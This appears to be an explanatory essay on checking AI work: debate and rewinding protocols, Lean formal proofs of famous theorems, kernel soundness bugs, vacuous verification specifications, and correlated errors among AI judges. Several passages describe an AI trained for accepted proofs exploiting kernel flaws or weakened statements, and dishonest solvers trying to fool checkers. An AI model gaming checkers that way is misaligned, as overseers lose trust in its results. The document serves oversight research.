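Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed *prover-estimator debate* to keep the advantages of narrowing a dispute without requiring anyone to find the flaw. One solver, the prover, defends an answer, and the other, the estimator, only judges how likely each claim is to be true.

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator states how likely each answer is to be right.
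2. The prover splits the question into a few smaller claims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for those claims, including how they depend on one another.
4. The prover picks one of the claims and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low.
5. They split that claim in the same way, and continue until the remaining claim is simple enough for a human to judge.

Each round is scored by comparing the estimator's probability for a claim with the one implied by its probabilities for the parts. If the prover correctly predicted the direction of any error, it gains in proportion to the size of the error. If it predicted the wrong direction, it loses, and the estimator gains whatever the prover loses. In the last round, the human's verdict replaces the estimator's probabilities. The stakes rise each round, so an honest prover who finally catches a false estimate more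 than recovers its earlier losses.

Suppose the prover claims that the 617-digit number is prime and splits the possible factors into ten ranges. The estimator can say that exactly one range contains the smaller factor and assign each range a 10% chance. These probabilities are consistent with the number not being prime. To gain much, the prover would have to show that one of them is badly wrong, which requires knowing where the factor is. If the prover picks a range at random, the 10% estimate is usually off by only ten percentage points. After another split into ten, the new estimate is usually off by only one percentage point.

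Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover who can answer all the smaller claims can win against any estimator, provided the argument is stable in a sense defined below. They also prove that for any dishonest prover, some estimator wins on average using about as much computation as the prover. These guarantees concern the incentives in training. They imply that a prover trained successfully under these rules will answer almost all questions correctly, but the judge can't use them to determine whether a particular answer is right.

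An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts cause only a small doubt about its conclusion. The number ρ (rho) measures this. If each part has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ% chance of being wrong. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works, and the question is what the majority found. Changing the majority would require overturning a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4. For a mathematical proof with a hundred steps that must all be correct, ρ is 100. A prover with only unstable arguments will tend to lose even when its answer is right. The first version of the paper, from 2025, defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and the July 2026 version corrects this.

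The human judges only one small claim per debate, but training may take many debates. The number needed for the results to show a difference between honesty and dishonesty grows roughly as ρ<sup>*d*</sup>, where *d* is the number of rounds. Five rounds would require about a thousand debates when ρ is 4 and ten billion when ρ is 100. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore suggest using computer-checked formal proofs for mathematical claims and debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

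The estimator may also need a lot of computation. The bound grows as 2<sup>3*q*</sup>, where *q* is the number of parts in each split, which gives a factor of 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a suitable estimator exists, but their procedure for constructing it needs the correct answers, so developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds something close to it.

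### Rewinding the solver

In a debate between two AI systems, the judge depends on at least one of them arguing for the right answer. If both support the same falsehood, nobody points it out. Guan and colleagues remove this dependence by resetting the AI system, which a developer can't do to a person. The checker can save the system's state, ask a question, and then restore the saved state, so that the system has no memory of the question.

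The method applies to a fixed procedure that combines many small judgements. One of the paper's examples is using hundreds of pages of records to decide which laws a company has broken. An expert could answer small questions about the records and a program could combine the answers, but the expert doesn't have time to answer every question.

1. The solver carries out the whole procedure and prepares a long record, including the answer it attributes to the expert at each point. It encodes the record so that two records that differ anywhere differ in many places.
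2. The checker saves the solver's state and asks what is written at one place in the record. The checker then restores the state and asks about another place, and uses a few such questions to test whether the record is consistent.
3. The checker picks some of the expert's supposed answers at random and puts the same questions to the real expert. If any answer differs, the checker rejects the result.

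The rewinding stops a dishonest solver from adapting its replies to earlier questions or answers, so they are as good as a record written down in advance. Barnes and Christiano had earlier proposed a similar idea to counter debaters who exploited ambiguous wording. They suggested saving a copy of a debater after each statement, so that an opponent could later ask the copy what the statement meant.

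The third step works only if the procedure is robust, meaning that its result stays the same when a small share of the expert's answers change. Suppose the result can change only if more than 10% of the answers do. A solver with a wrong result and a consistent record must then have falsified more than 10% of the answers, and checking eighteen random ones with the expert exposes this about 85% of the time. Allowing for errors in the other steps, Guan and colleagues prove that one run of their basic protocol approves a wrong result with probability at most one third. Thirteen runs reduce this to less than one in a million, and the limit holds even if the solver has unlimited computing power.

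Guan and colleagues tested the method by replacing the expert with an image classifier like the one in the 2018 debate experiment. The procedure asked the classifier about many random six-pixel views of a digit and took a majority vote. To keep the chance of approving a wrong answer to about one in a trillion, the checker typically had to ask the classifier only about 76 questions, even when the full procedure asked 67 million. For the larger procedures, the solver's work took about 60 times as long as running the procedure alone.

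The experiment shows that the method runs, but it was an easy case. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that, for a simple majority vote, the checker could have estimated the result without a solver by sampling about the same number of views. They also chose images for which the vote was robust. The method would be more useful for procedures in which later questions depend on earlier answers, but they did not test any procedures of that kind.

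It also works only if the solver has no outside storage, because a note saved elsewhere would survive the rewinding and could reveal what the checker had already asked. The checker must first process a full description of the procedure, unless it has a simple, repetitive structure, but doing so once is enough for many cases. If a single wrong judgement can change the result, as in a proof with 1,000 essential steps, the checker has to ask the expert about every step. Both rewinding and prover-estimator debate are therefore subject to the limit that Barnes and Christiano described, and they save the most work on arguments that still hold when some steps are wrong.

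### Exact questions and trustworthy steps

All of these methods need a question with an exact meaning, such as "Is *C* the product of *A* and *B*?" The question "Is this a good plan?" has no exact meaning, though somebody could write a procedure that breaks that question into thousands of smaller ones and combines an expert's answers. A proof would then show that the solver had reported the procedure's result correctly, but not that the procedure measures whether the plan is good.

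These protocols also need someone or something to judge the smallest steps correctly. Guan and colleagues' protocol treats the expert's answers as correct by definition. If the expert wrongly believes that a type of payment is legal, the checker will confirm the wrong conclusion with great confidence, and repeating the protocol will not correct the error. Irving and colleagues worry that people judge arguments by whether they already believe the conclusion, and suggest combining several judges' votes, training judges, or finding out which questions people can't judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list consistent human error as a problem that future protocols need to address.

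Some knowledge may not break down into steps that a layperson can judge. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts are often justified in being 90% confident of a claim even when they couldn't write an argument for it in a reasonable time that a layperson could verify step by step. Their confidence may come from having seen many similar cases. An AI system may have learned a great deal in the same way, and a judge can't check such knowledge by following an argument.

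## What does a formal proof settle, and what must people still check?

The methods in the last section still need someone to judge the smallest steps of an argument. In a formal proof, every step is small and exact enough for a computer to check. People must still decide whether the proved statement is the one they meant to prove, and whether they trust the software that checked it. In the autumn of 2026, AI companies released formal proofs far too long for anyone to read, and mathematicians had to answer both questions quickly.

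### How Lean checks a proof

*Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) restates the exact definition of a proof that David Hilbert gave about a century ago. A proof is a list of statements. Each statement is either an axiom (a starting assumption) or follows from two earlier ones by a single rule, which allows *B* to be added if the list already contains *A* and "*A* implies *B*". A computer can check the list entry by entry without interpreting the statements. But these lists are extremely long, and Nesterov knows of no mathematician who has submitted an article in this form.

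A proof assistant is software for writing and checking proofs at this level of detail. Lean, which Leo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft, is the most popular one among mathematicians, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). Its rules differ from Hilbert's, but checking that a proof follows them is just as mechanical. A theorem in Lean has a *statement*, which sets out the claim, and a *proof*, which is code that Lean can use to construct every step. A small part of Lean called the *kernel* then accepts or rejects the steps.

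Suppose someone wants to prove that 3 divides 60, and a library already contains the theorem that if *a* divides *b* and *b* divides *c*, then *a* divides *c*. The proof applies that theorem with *a*, *b* and *c* set to 3, 12 and 60, and supplies the two facts needed, that 3 divides 12 and that 12 divides 60. The kernel checks that each fact matches the theorem's conditions for those values. If the first fact were "3 divides 15" instead, the kernel would reject the proof because 15 does not match 12, even though the conclusion is true.

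Lean users usually write short instructions that make the computer search for the steps of a proof. The search may be faulty, or an AI system may have written the whole proof, but the kernel checks the result either way. A formal proof is therefore a certificate like those in the previous section, and whoever checks it needs to trust only the kernel and the statement.

Both the statement and the proof can draw on Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean. Hales reports that it contains nearly 300,000 theorems, over 100,000 definitions and 2.5 million lines of code, from more than 700 contributors. Authors who use Mathlib don't have to prove basic facts again. They can also use definitions that experts have already examined, which matters more for the checking that people must still do.

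Until recently, formal proofs were rare because they took so long to write. Formalising Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, took a team about 20 person-years and about 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which its AI had written in 11 days. Line counts are a poor measure of the mathematics, since AI systems write far more code than they need to. But a computer can now do in days what used to take people years, so the shortage is now of people to judge what the proofs are worth.

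### Four questions

"The proof has been checked in Lean" can mean several things. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, lists four questions to ask before relying on that claim, especially when an AI system wrote the code:

1. Does the formal statement match the intended one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
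4. Is the proof valid?

People must check that a formal statement matches the intended claim. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a<sup>n</sup>* + *b<sup>n</sup>* = *c<sup>n</sup>* when *n* is 3 or more. Buzzard gives a two-line Lean version that looks right but is false. It covers all natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c*, which in Lean include zero, and 0<sup>3</sup> + 0<sup>3</sup> = 0<sup>3</sup>. Lean still compiles it, because a false statement can be well formed.

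Someone would soon notice that slip, because nobody could prove the theorem as written. A slip that makes the theorem too easy to prove is more dangerous. Suppose the author had required *n* to be at least 3 and at most 2. No number meets both conditions, so the statement would rule out nothing, and Lean would accept a one-line proof of it. A solver rewarded for proofs that compile could earn its reward much more easily with that version than with the real theorem.

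Compiling means running the code so that Lean constructs the steps of the proof. A large proof takes a powerful computer to compile. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its Fermat proof, his computer ran out of memory, and he told the company he could make no claims until he had seen the code compile. Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled on it. He had first put the code in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, because unknown code could delete files, for example.

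The third question remains open even when the code compiles and the statement looks right, because Lean lets authors add their own notation and automation. A hostile author could use these to change what a familiar-looking line means. An author can also add axioms, so someone could declare Fermat's Last Theorem to be an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, and a normal proof uses only three standard ones.

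The precautions worth taking depend on where the proof came from. *Validating a Lean Proof*, the official guide in the Lean Language Reference, separates honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which try to mislead. It puts unreviewed AI-written proofs in the second group and recommends checking them with a tool called comparator. The person checking the proof writes the statement to be proved in a file the solver can't change. Comparator then builds the proof in a sandbox, exports the finished steps as plain data, and confirms that they prove exactly that statement using only permitted axioms.

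### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeros of the zeta function, the points where its value is zero. These points govern how the prime numbers are spread out. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had made with Claude, in 17 million lines of Lean with no accompanying paper. That is probably more Lean code than humans have ever written, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). The next day the organisations around Lean certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). Nobody had read the proof, and the organisations instead went through Buzzard's four questions.

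Mathlib contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis before anyone proved it, and experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted the statement. According to the statement, if zeta is zero at a complex number *s*, and *s* is neither a negative even number nor 1, then *s* has a real part of ½. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* tests the statement by removing each condition in turn. Without the condition about negative even numbers, the statement is false, because zeta is zero at all of them.

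The condition that *s* is not 1 excludes a point where zeta has no value. Every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns zeta a value there, about −0.977. David Loeffler, a specialist, left the condition out of his first formal statement of the hypothesis, which was one line long, and two other specialists, Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg, had to point out the danger. If the assigned value had been zero, the formal hypothesis would have been false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers. It isn't zero, so the condition changes nothing, and this can also be proved in Lean.

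Dozens of people reported compiling the code, and all obtained the same exported proof. The fullest public log is in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* by Sutherland (2026), an MIT mathematician who ran the checks with the help of Claude Code. All 175,187 files compiled without errors on the day of the release.

To check that Alpöge's code proved the right statement, volunteers put the statement in a separate file that imported only Mathlib. Two independent tools compared this statement with the theorem the code proved, and they matched. Sutherland also confirmed that the 8,322 Mathlib files the code used were byte-for-byte the same as the official copies, which rules out a doctored definition of zeta. He confirmed, too, that the theorem depended only on the three standard axioms.

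Lean's own kernel accepted every step of the exported proof, which takes up about 62 gigabytes, and so did several checkers written by other people in other programming languages. One of these, nanoda, took 28 minutes. Another, con-leche, checked nearly 1.5 million definitions and theorems in just over three minutes. Con-leche and a related checker come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is sound. Two older versions of these checkers gave no result because they did not support a kind of definition in the proof.

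Williams points out that the proof could now be wrong only if all of these programs had failed. That is a remote possibility, though how remote depends on whether the programs could share a weakness, which the next section discusses. People checked only one line, which they read carefully, and the definitions behind it, which they had examined over several years for other reasons.

The same release also generalised the hypothesis to a family of related functions. Mathlib had no ready-made statement of this generalisation, and Alpöge wrote three statements about the family. *The Twenty Lines* shows that two of them exclude genuine exceptions only because they use a strict inequality (less than, rather than less than or equal to). It finds nothing wrong with the three statements, which are short, but they had not had years of scrutiny, so trust in the generalisation depends on more recent checks.

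On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems that is easier to handle, at about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reported that six kernels accepted it after a five-hour run. The theorems are worded identically, but the new version uses a different edition of Mathlib, in which some lower-level definitions have changed. Sutherland noted that nobody had formally checked that the two versions are equivalent. The difference is unlikely to matter, but the meaning of a Lean statement depends on every definition beneath it, so identically worded theorems can mean different things.

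People don't yet understand the proof. Rubinstein's working guide, which he wrote with AI help, had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still relied on thirteen assumptions it did not prove. People disagree about whether something so hard to understand counts as mathematical knowledge, and De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that it isn't really a proof. The checks were enough for someone who only needs to know whether the hypothesis is true.

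### When the statement itself is long

The Riemann case was easy because the statement fits on one line. Other famous problems are much harder to state in Lean. The Hodge conjecture, an unsolved problem in geometry, requires concepts that Mathlib does not yet define. In November 2026, a proposed Lean statement of it, without a proof, needed over 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib. At a minute a line, a reader would need about four working weeks to read it and could easily miss an error.

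The company Axiom produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. These groups are the building blocks of the mathematics of symmetry, and the classification lists all of them, in several infinite families plus 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. To state the theorem, Axiom's code has to define everything on the list. The file with the statement imports more than 250,000 lines from an AI-generated library, about 5,600 of which contain the relevant definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

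He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system managed to prove it. This carries some weight, though it sounds circular. If the code had defined some other group in place of one of the sporadic groups, the real one would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and could have no valid proof. The argument is weaker against a definition that is too loose. If a faulty entry covered more groups than it should, the theorem would still be true, and easier to prove, but it would not be the classification.

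The length of a statement depends partly on what the library already contains. The definition of zeta also rests on a great deal of code, but people had checked that code and thousands of other results use it, so a mistake would probably have caused a problem in one of them. Once Mathlib contains reviewed definitions for the Hodge conjecture, that statement will be short too. But people review definitions slowly, and AI can now generate them much faster than people can read them. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome a large, coordinated effort to put mathematics into Lean, but are deeply concerned about calls to do it as quickly as possible. They expect that a badly done effort would waste resources at best, and more likely do lasting damage.

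### The papers OpenAI released

OpenAI had published a much more mixed collection on October 6. It contained 722 manuscripts by an internal AI model on 372 mathematical problems. OpenAI withdrew three of them within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). One contained a sign error that invalidated an argument, and the other two depended on it.

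About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, and none of the three withdrawn papers did. This is encouraging, since the kernel rejects a proof that fails because of a wrong sign, but it is weak evidence. All three withdrawals trace back to a single mistake, and a mistake placed at random would more likely than not have landed among the papers without code. The way the kernel checks proofs is a better reason for confidence in the papers with code, but only if the code proves what the paper claims.

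Of 290 results that came with Lean code, Buzzard counted around 38, or about 13%, whose code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, in full generality. The main theorem in its Lean file corresponds to the paper's Corollary 5.4, a lesser result, though Buzzard calls it impressive. OpenAI had not claimed that these files stated the papers' main theorems. Buzzard's impression is that OpenAI released the collection before some of the formal work was complete.

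Readers who saw only the totals could have got a different impression. Signal Desk's *'Pure insanity'* (2026) gives OpenAI's own figure as 300 main results formalised, against 719 manuscripts. Somebody who can read Lean has to compare each file with its paper to notice that it proves a corollary, though they don't need to follow the proof. In mid-November Buzzard wrote that for many of the papers nobody had yet gone through all four questions, though he had no reason to expect failures.

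### When the kernel is wrong

All of this assumes that the kernel rejects every invalid proof, but in the summer of 2026 Lean's kernel accepted an invalid one. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually leads to 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, the rule gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Kumar's proof used no extra axioms, and both Lean's kernel and nanoda accepted it.

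The proof was worthless because it exploited a flaw in the kernel that made it possible to prove anything, including that 0 equals 1. According to the timeline in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, which Brossard (2026) sent to a security mailing list, another programmer traced the proof to the flaw three days later, and de Moura submitted a repair the same day. Lean's developers say Kumar made the proof with AI assistance, in an account that the forum user skybrian quoted at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

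Nanoda's acceptance was more disturbing, since people had written it independently so that it would not repeat the kernel's mistakes. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) explains that nanoda did not have the kernel's flaw but had an unrelated one, and that someone could build a single proof to get past both. Two checkers with different weaknesses protect well against accidents, but less well against someone who studies both.

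The Collatz proof was one of several such cases in 2026:

- A few days earlier, Lean's developers had repaired a different kernel flaw, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), it did not affect people who used comparator.
- In August they repaired more. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) credits OpenAI's internal models with finding one of these flaws, and nanoda caught the false proofs that an OpenAI agent built on it. Nanoda did not catch the false proof for another flaw, which the developers believe a third checker, lean4lean, would have rejected.
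- A security company then produced a tiny "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem, which it described in Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*. The kernel was not at fault this time. The proof relied on running compiled code, and the list of axioms showed it, so anyone who printed the list would have seen a fourth entry beside the three standard ones.

Proof assistants had flaws before AI systems looked for them. *Lean4Lean* (2024), which describes the checker of that name, reports a flaw in Lean that came to light during work to prove parts of the kernel correct. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that people have found others in Isabelle, an older system, and in many more. A mathematician who makes an honest mistake is very unlikely to hit on the exact construction that a flaw lets through. But an AI system trained to get proofs accepted tries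 enormous numbers of things, and it would get the same reward for exploiting a kernel flaw as for proving a theorem. Like Wentworth's solver, it looks for whatever gets past the checker. "This is going to keep happening", de Moura wrote after the Collatz affair.

Damage from a kernel bug is easier to repair than damage from a human checker's mistakes. Once developers correct the kernel, anyone can run every old proof through the new version, whereas a referee's review can't be rerun. The fastest checker takes minutes on the Riemann proof. Alpöge's proof compiled under the August version of Lean, which included all repairs made up to then. That version still allowed the trick used in the false Fermat proof, but the axiom list for Alpöge's proof rules that trick out.

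It also helped that the Collatz problem is famous. A claimed disproof of it attracts people who want to know how it was done, and someone found the flaw within three days. A false proof of a dull technical fact deep in payment software might have gone unnoticed much longer.

### Proofs about programs

Formal proofs can also cover software. In the programming language Dafny, the developer writes a specification next to the code, and a verifier tries to prove that the code meets it for every permitted input. This is a much stronger guarantee than testing gives. The sorting function that drops repeated numbers could pass thousands of random tests, but it would fail verification against the full specification, because the proof must also cover lists that contain repeats. Amazon has used Dafny for the code that controls permissions on its cloud services, and Intel has used it for encryption libraries,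 according to *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026).

AI has made such proofs much easier to produce. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave AI models 12,504 formal specifications and asked them to write programs and prove that the programs met the specifications. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in a system for Rust, and 27% in Lean. The researchers also report that success at a related task, writing the proofs for Dafny programs, had risen from 68% to 96% within a year. Adding plain-English descriptions of the tasks did not significantly improve the results, so the formal specifications already contained what the models needed. The figures are surely higher by now.

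A client who can't program can run a verifier on a program and its proof and know, without understanding the code, that it does what the specification requires, but somebody still has to judge the specification.

The proof also applies to the program as its source code defines it, but a computer runs a compiled version, which can behave differently. The false Fermat proof arose because the compiled form of one of Lean's text functions did not match its definition. Verified software in general carries this risk. Con-leche, the checker that comes with a proof of its own correctness, carries a small risk of the same kind because Lean's compiler translates it too.

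### What "verified" can hide

A specification can be so weak that an incorrect program satisfies it. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that should return the largest number in a list, with a specification that requires only that the result not be negative. A function that always returns 0 would pass verification, even though it gives the wrong answer for the list 5, 3, 7. A better specification would require the result to be in the list and to be at least as large as every other number in it.

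Vempaty and colleagues measured how often programs labelled "verified" have a real specification. They had Claude Opus 4.7 use a published method to write Dafny programs for simple programming problems, and the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. Only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a proof that referred to a separate specification of the task. Nearly 95% placed no requirement on the result. For those, the verifier had confirmed properties such as termination, which also holds for a function that always returns 0.

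The figures undermine the acceptance rate as a measure of quality. A developer could truthfully advertise the 99.1%, but most clients would misunderstand it. The figures do not mean that 98% of the programs were wrong, however. The reproduced method relied on tests to judge the results and did not call for such requirements, and a requirement written directly into the code can be good without referring to a separate specification.

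They also tested their own system, which writes a specification first and rejects any program whose proof does not refer to it. On two sets of Rust problems, 11% and 15% of the programs that passed still failed hidden tests. Some failures may have other causes, such as a bad test. But if the verifier and the translation into Rust worked, most of these specifications left out something the task required. The AI wrote both the specification and the program, so checking one against the other has the same weakness as checking a program against tests written by its solver.

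### Is the specification as hard as the program?

Wentworth objected that writing an exact specification for verified software takes at least as much work as writing the program. If so, a proof only moves the difficulty from the program to the specification, and a client who couldn't judge the program can't judge the specification either.

The objection is wrong for some programs. A file compression program may have thousands of lines of intricate code, but its central requirement, that compressing a file and then decompressing it gives back the original, takes one line. When a programmer replaces a slow, simple function with a fast, complicated one, the slow function can serve as the specification, and the proof has to show that both always give the same result. Requirements that only forbid something, such as reading another program's memory, are often short too, and the same wording can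 apply to thousands of programs.

The payroll software from earlier is different because writing down exactly everything that decides what people are paid is most of the programming. Short specifications also leave things out, such as how long a program may take. A compression program that takes a week on certain files still meets the one-line requirement.

People are unreliable at checking whether a formal specification matches the intended task, even when the programs are small. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used three AI systems to audit CLEVER, a set of 161 programming tasks with formal specifications in Lean. They found arguably wrong specifications in 80 of the tasks, and the people who built the benchmark had accepted all 80. Some of these are open to dispute, because a task in plain English can have several defensible readings and the reference specification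 sometimes followed a different reading from the auditors'. But the benchmark's builders were specialists in formal specification working on short, self-contained problems, and they had good reason to get them right.

The best AI systems did well by comparison, writing arguably valid specifications for 98.8% of the tasks and certifying programs against up to 92.3% of the sound reference specifications. So a client may soon get a better specification from an AI than from a human expert. The client would then need another way to tell whether the specification is good, because the verifier checks only that the program meets it.

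A client who cannot write a specification can still examine one. The client can try it on examples, much as Vempaty and colleagues recommend. Their check turns the specification into a small program and feeds it both correct and incorrect results. For the largest number in 5, 3 and 7, the program should accept 7 and reject 0, and the weak specification fails at once. The client can also prove simple consequences of the specification. *The Twenty Lines* does this with the Riemann hypothesis by removing a condition and having Lean prove what goes wrong. Both methods let the client work with particular cases, which are much easier to judge than a general rule.

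These methods find only the faults that somebody thinks to look for. A payroll clerk can check that the specification gives the right figure for each of fifty past payslips. But if none of those fifty employees changed jobs mid-month, the specification may still be wrong for employees who do, and a program proved to meet it will then pay them the wrong amount.

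## When do independent checks add up?

Several people or AI systems checking the same work can give much better assurance than one, even if none of them could have done the work themselves. This is true only if they tend to miss different errors.

Suppose three checkers each miss 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, meaning that a miss by one doesn't make a miss by another more likely, all three miss the same error 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). Now suppose they all learned from a textbook that leaves out one topic, and that this topic accounts for 10% of errors. Each checker misses all of those errors and, independently, one in nine of the rest, so each still misses 20% overall. But all three now miss the same error about 10.1% of the time, roughly thirteen times as often as when their misses were independent. Adding seven more checkers with the same training would lower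 this only to about 10%, whereas ten independent checkers would all miss the same error about once in ten million.

Agreement between checkers is evidence that an answer is right because they are less likely to all approve a wrong answer than a right one. Suppose half of a solver's answers contain an error, and each of three checkers independently approves 90% of the right answers. If all three approve an answer, the chance that it is wrong falls from 50% to about 1% if they miss errors independently, but only to 12% if they share a blind spot. This calculation doesn't depend on whether the checkers could have found the answer themselves.

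Blind spots do more damage when a solver keeps trying until something passes. If it submits fifty wrong answers with errors chosen at random, the chance that at least one gets past all three checkers is about 33% when the checkers are independent and 99.5% when they share the blind spot.

### The same program written 27 times

Engineers have made software safer by combining programs that have different errors. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program from one specification, and the system runs all the versions and uses the majority output. Some systems use two versions and treat a disagreement as a warning. For example, a Swedish railway system turned its signals red when its two versions disagreed.

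*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities write the same program without discussing it. The program had to check simulated radar data against 15 conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million more tests and compared the outputs with those of a trusted version.

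Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times. If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, this would have happened about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two of the tests, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults involved more than one program, and all the shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed appeared at both universities. For instance, the program sometimes had to decide whether three points lay on a straight line. More than one student checked only whether the angle at one of the points was zero, forgetting that 180 degrees also means a straight line. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, and that ordinary testing removes individual slips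 but leaves common misconceptions behind.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave AI coding agents the same specification. The agents used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed all 200 tests.

| | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions tested | 27 | 48 |
| Versions that never failed | 6 | 27 |
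| Joint failures expected if independent | about 127 | about 115 |
| Joint failures observed | 1,255 | 429 |

The most common fault was again a geometry mistake. Many agents, when asked about the smallest circle containing three points, calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is much too large when the points lie nearly in a line. This mistake appeared in programs in all three languages.

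Combining versions still helped. Ron and colleagues simulated a majority vote for every group of three versions, and the average number of failures per million tests fell from 387 to 131. However, one bad version caused more than half of all the failures, and discarding it without any voting would have cut the average to about 173. Voting also can't correct a mistake that most of the versions in a group share, and the worst groups still failed 419 times per million tests.

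### How often AI models make the same mistake

AI models from different companies often learn from similar text and are trained in similar ways. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. In one dataset, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random wrong choices. In another, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

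Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models, after allowing for the agreement that accuracy alone produces. They also found that AI judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for the models' accuracy. Kim and colleagues explain that this can happen because a judge that would have given the same wrong answer marks it as right.

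Newer models also tend to make mistakes on the same cases. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had AI judges decide which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. A majority vote among the three was right 93.3% of the time, whereas three independent judges of the same accuracy would have reached about 98%.

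Hossain and colleagues convert the overlap into an equivalent number of independent judges. If *n* judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the equivalent number is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

Hossain and colleagues made ten judges from five weaker models by giving each model two different sets of instructions. Their errors had a correlation of 0.21, so the ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. The three leading models' errors had a correlation of 0.56, which by the same formula makes them equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be equivalent to only 1.8. The formula measures how much averaging reduces random variation, so it doesn't directly predict how accurate a vote will be.

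Choosing judges that differ more can make a panel less accurate. Adding five weaker models to a panel of six leading ones doubled the number of independent judges it was equivalent to, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a panel of only GPT-5.6, Claude and Grok. On another set of questions, where the leading models were much less accurate, the mixed panel did best.

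Studies of other tasks have found even stronger overlap:

- On legal questions, models that erred picked the same wrong option 87% of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.
- In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models. The usual range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.
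- On numerical estimates, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that 30 answers from different small models were worth about 1.65 independent ones.

Some of the overlap could come from mistakes in the answer keys. If a key is wrong, accurate models will all seem to make the same error, and a few such cases would matter a lot for models that err only 8% of the time. But in the study of numerical estimates, the researchers flagged 5.5% of the answers as possibly wrong, and removing them made little difference to the results.

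Models' errors seem to overlap less when they check longer pieces of work. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested how well three leading models judge whether research and coding work meets lists of requirements. On average, their sets of errors overlapped by 16% for research and 21% for coding, partly because some models were stricter than others. These overlaps may still be higher than chance, since two independent checkers that each err on 10% of cases would share only about 5% of all the errors that either makes.

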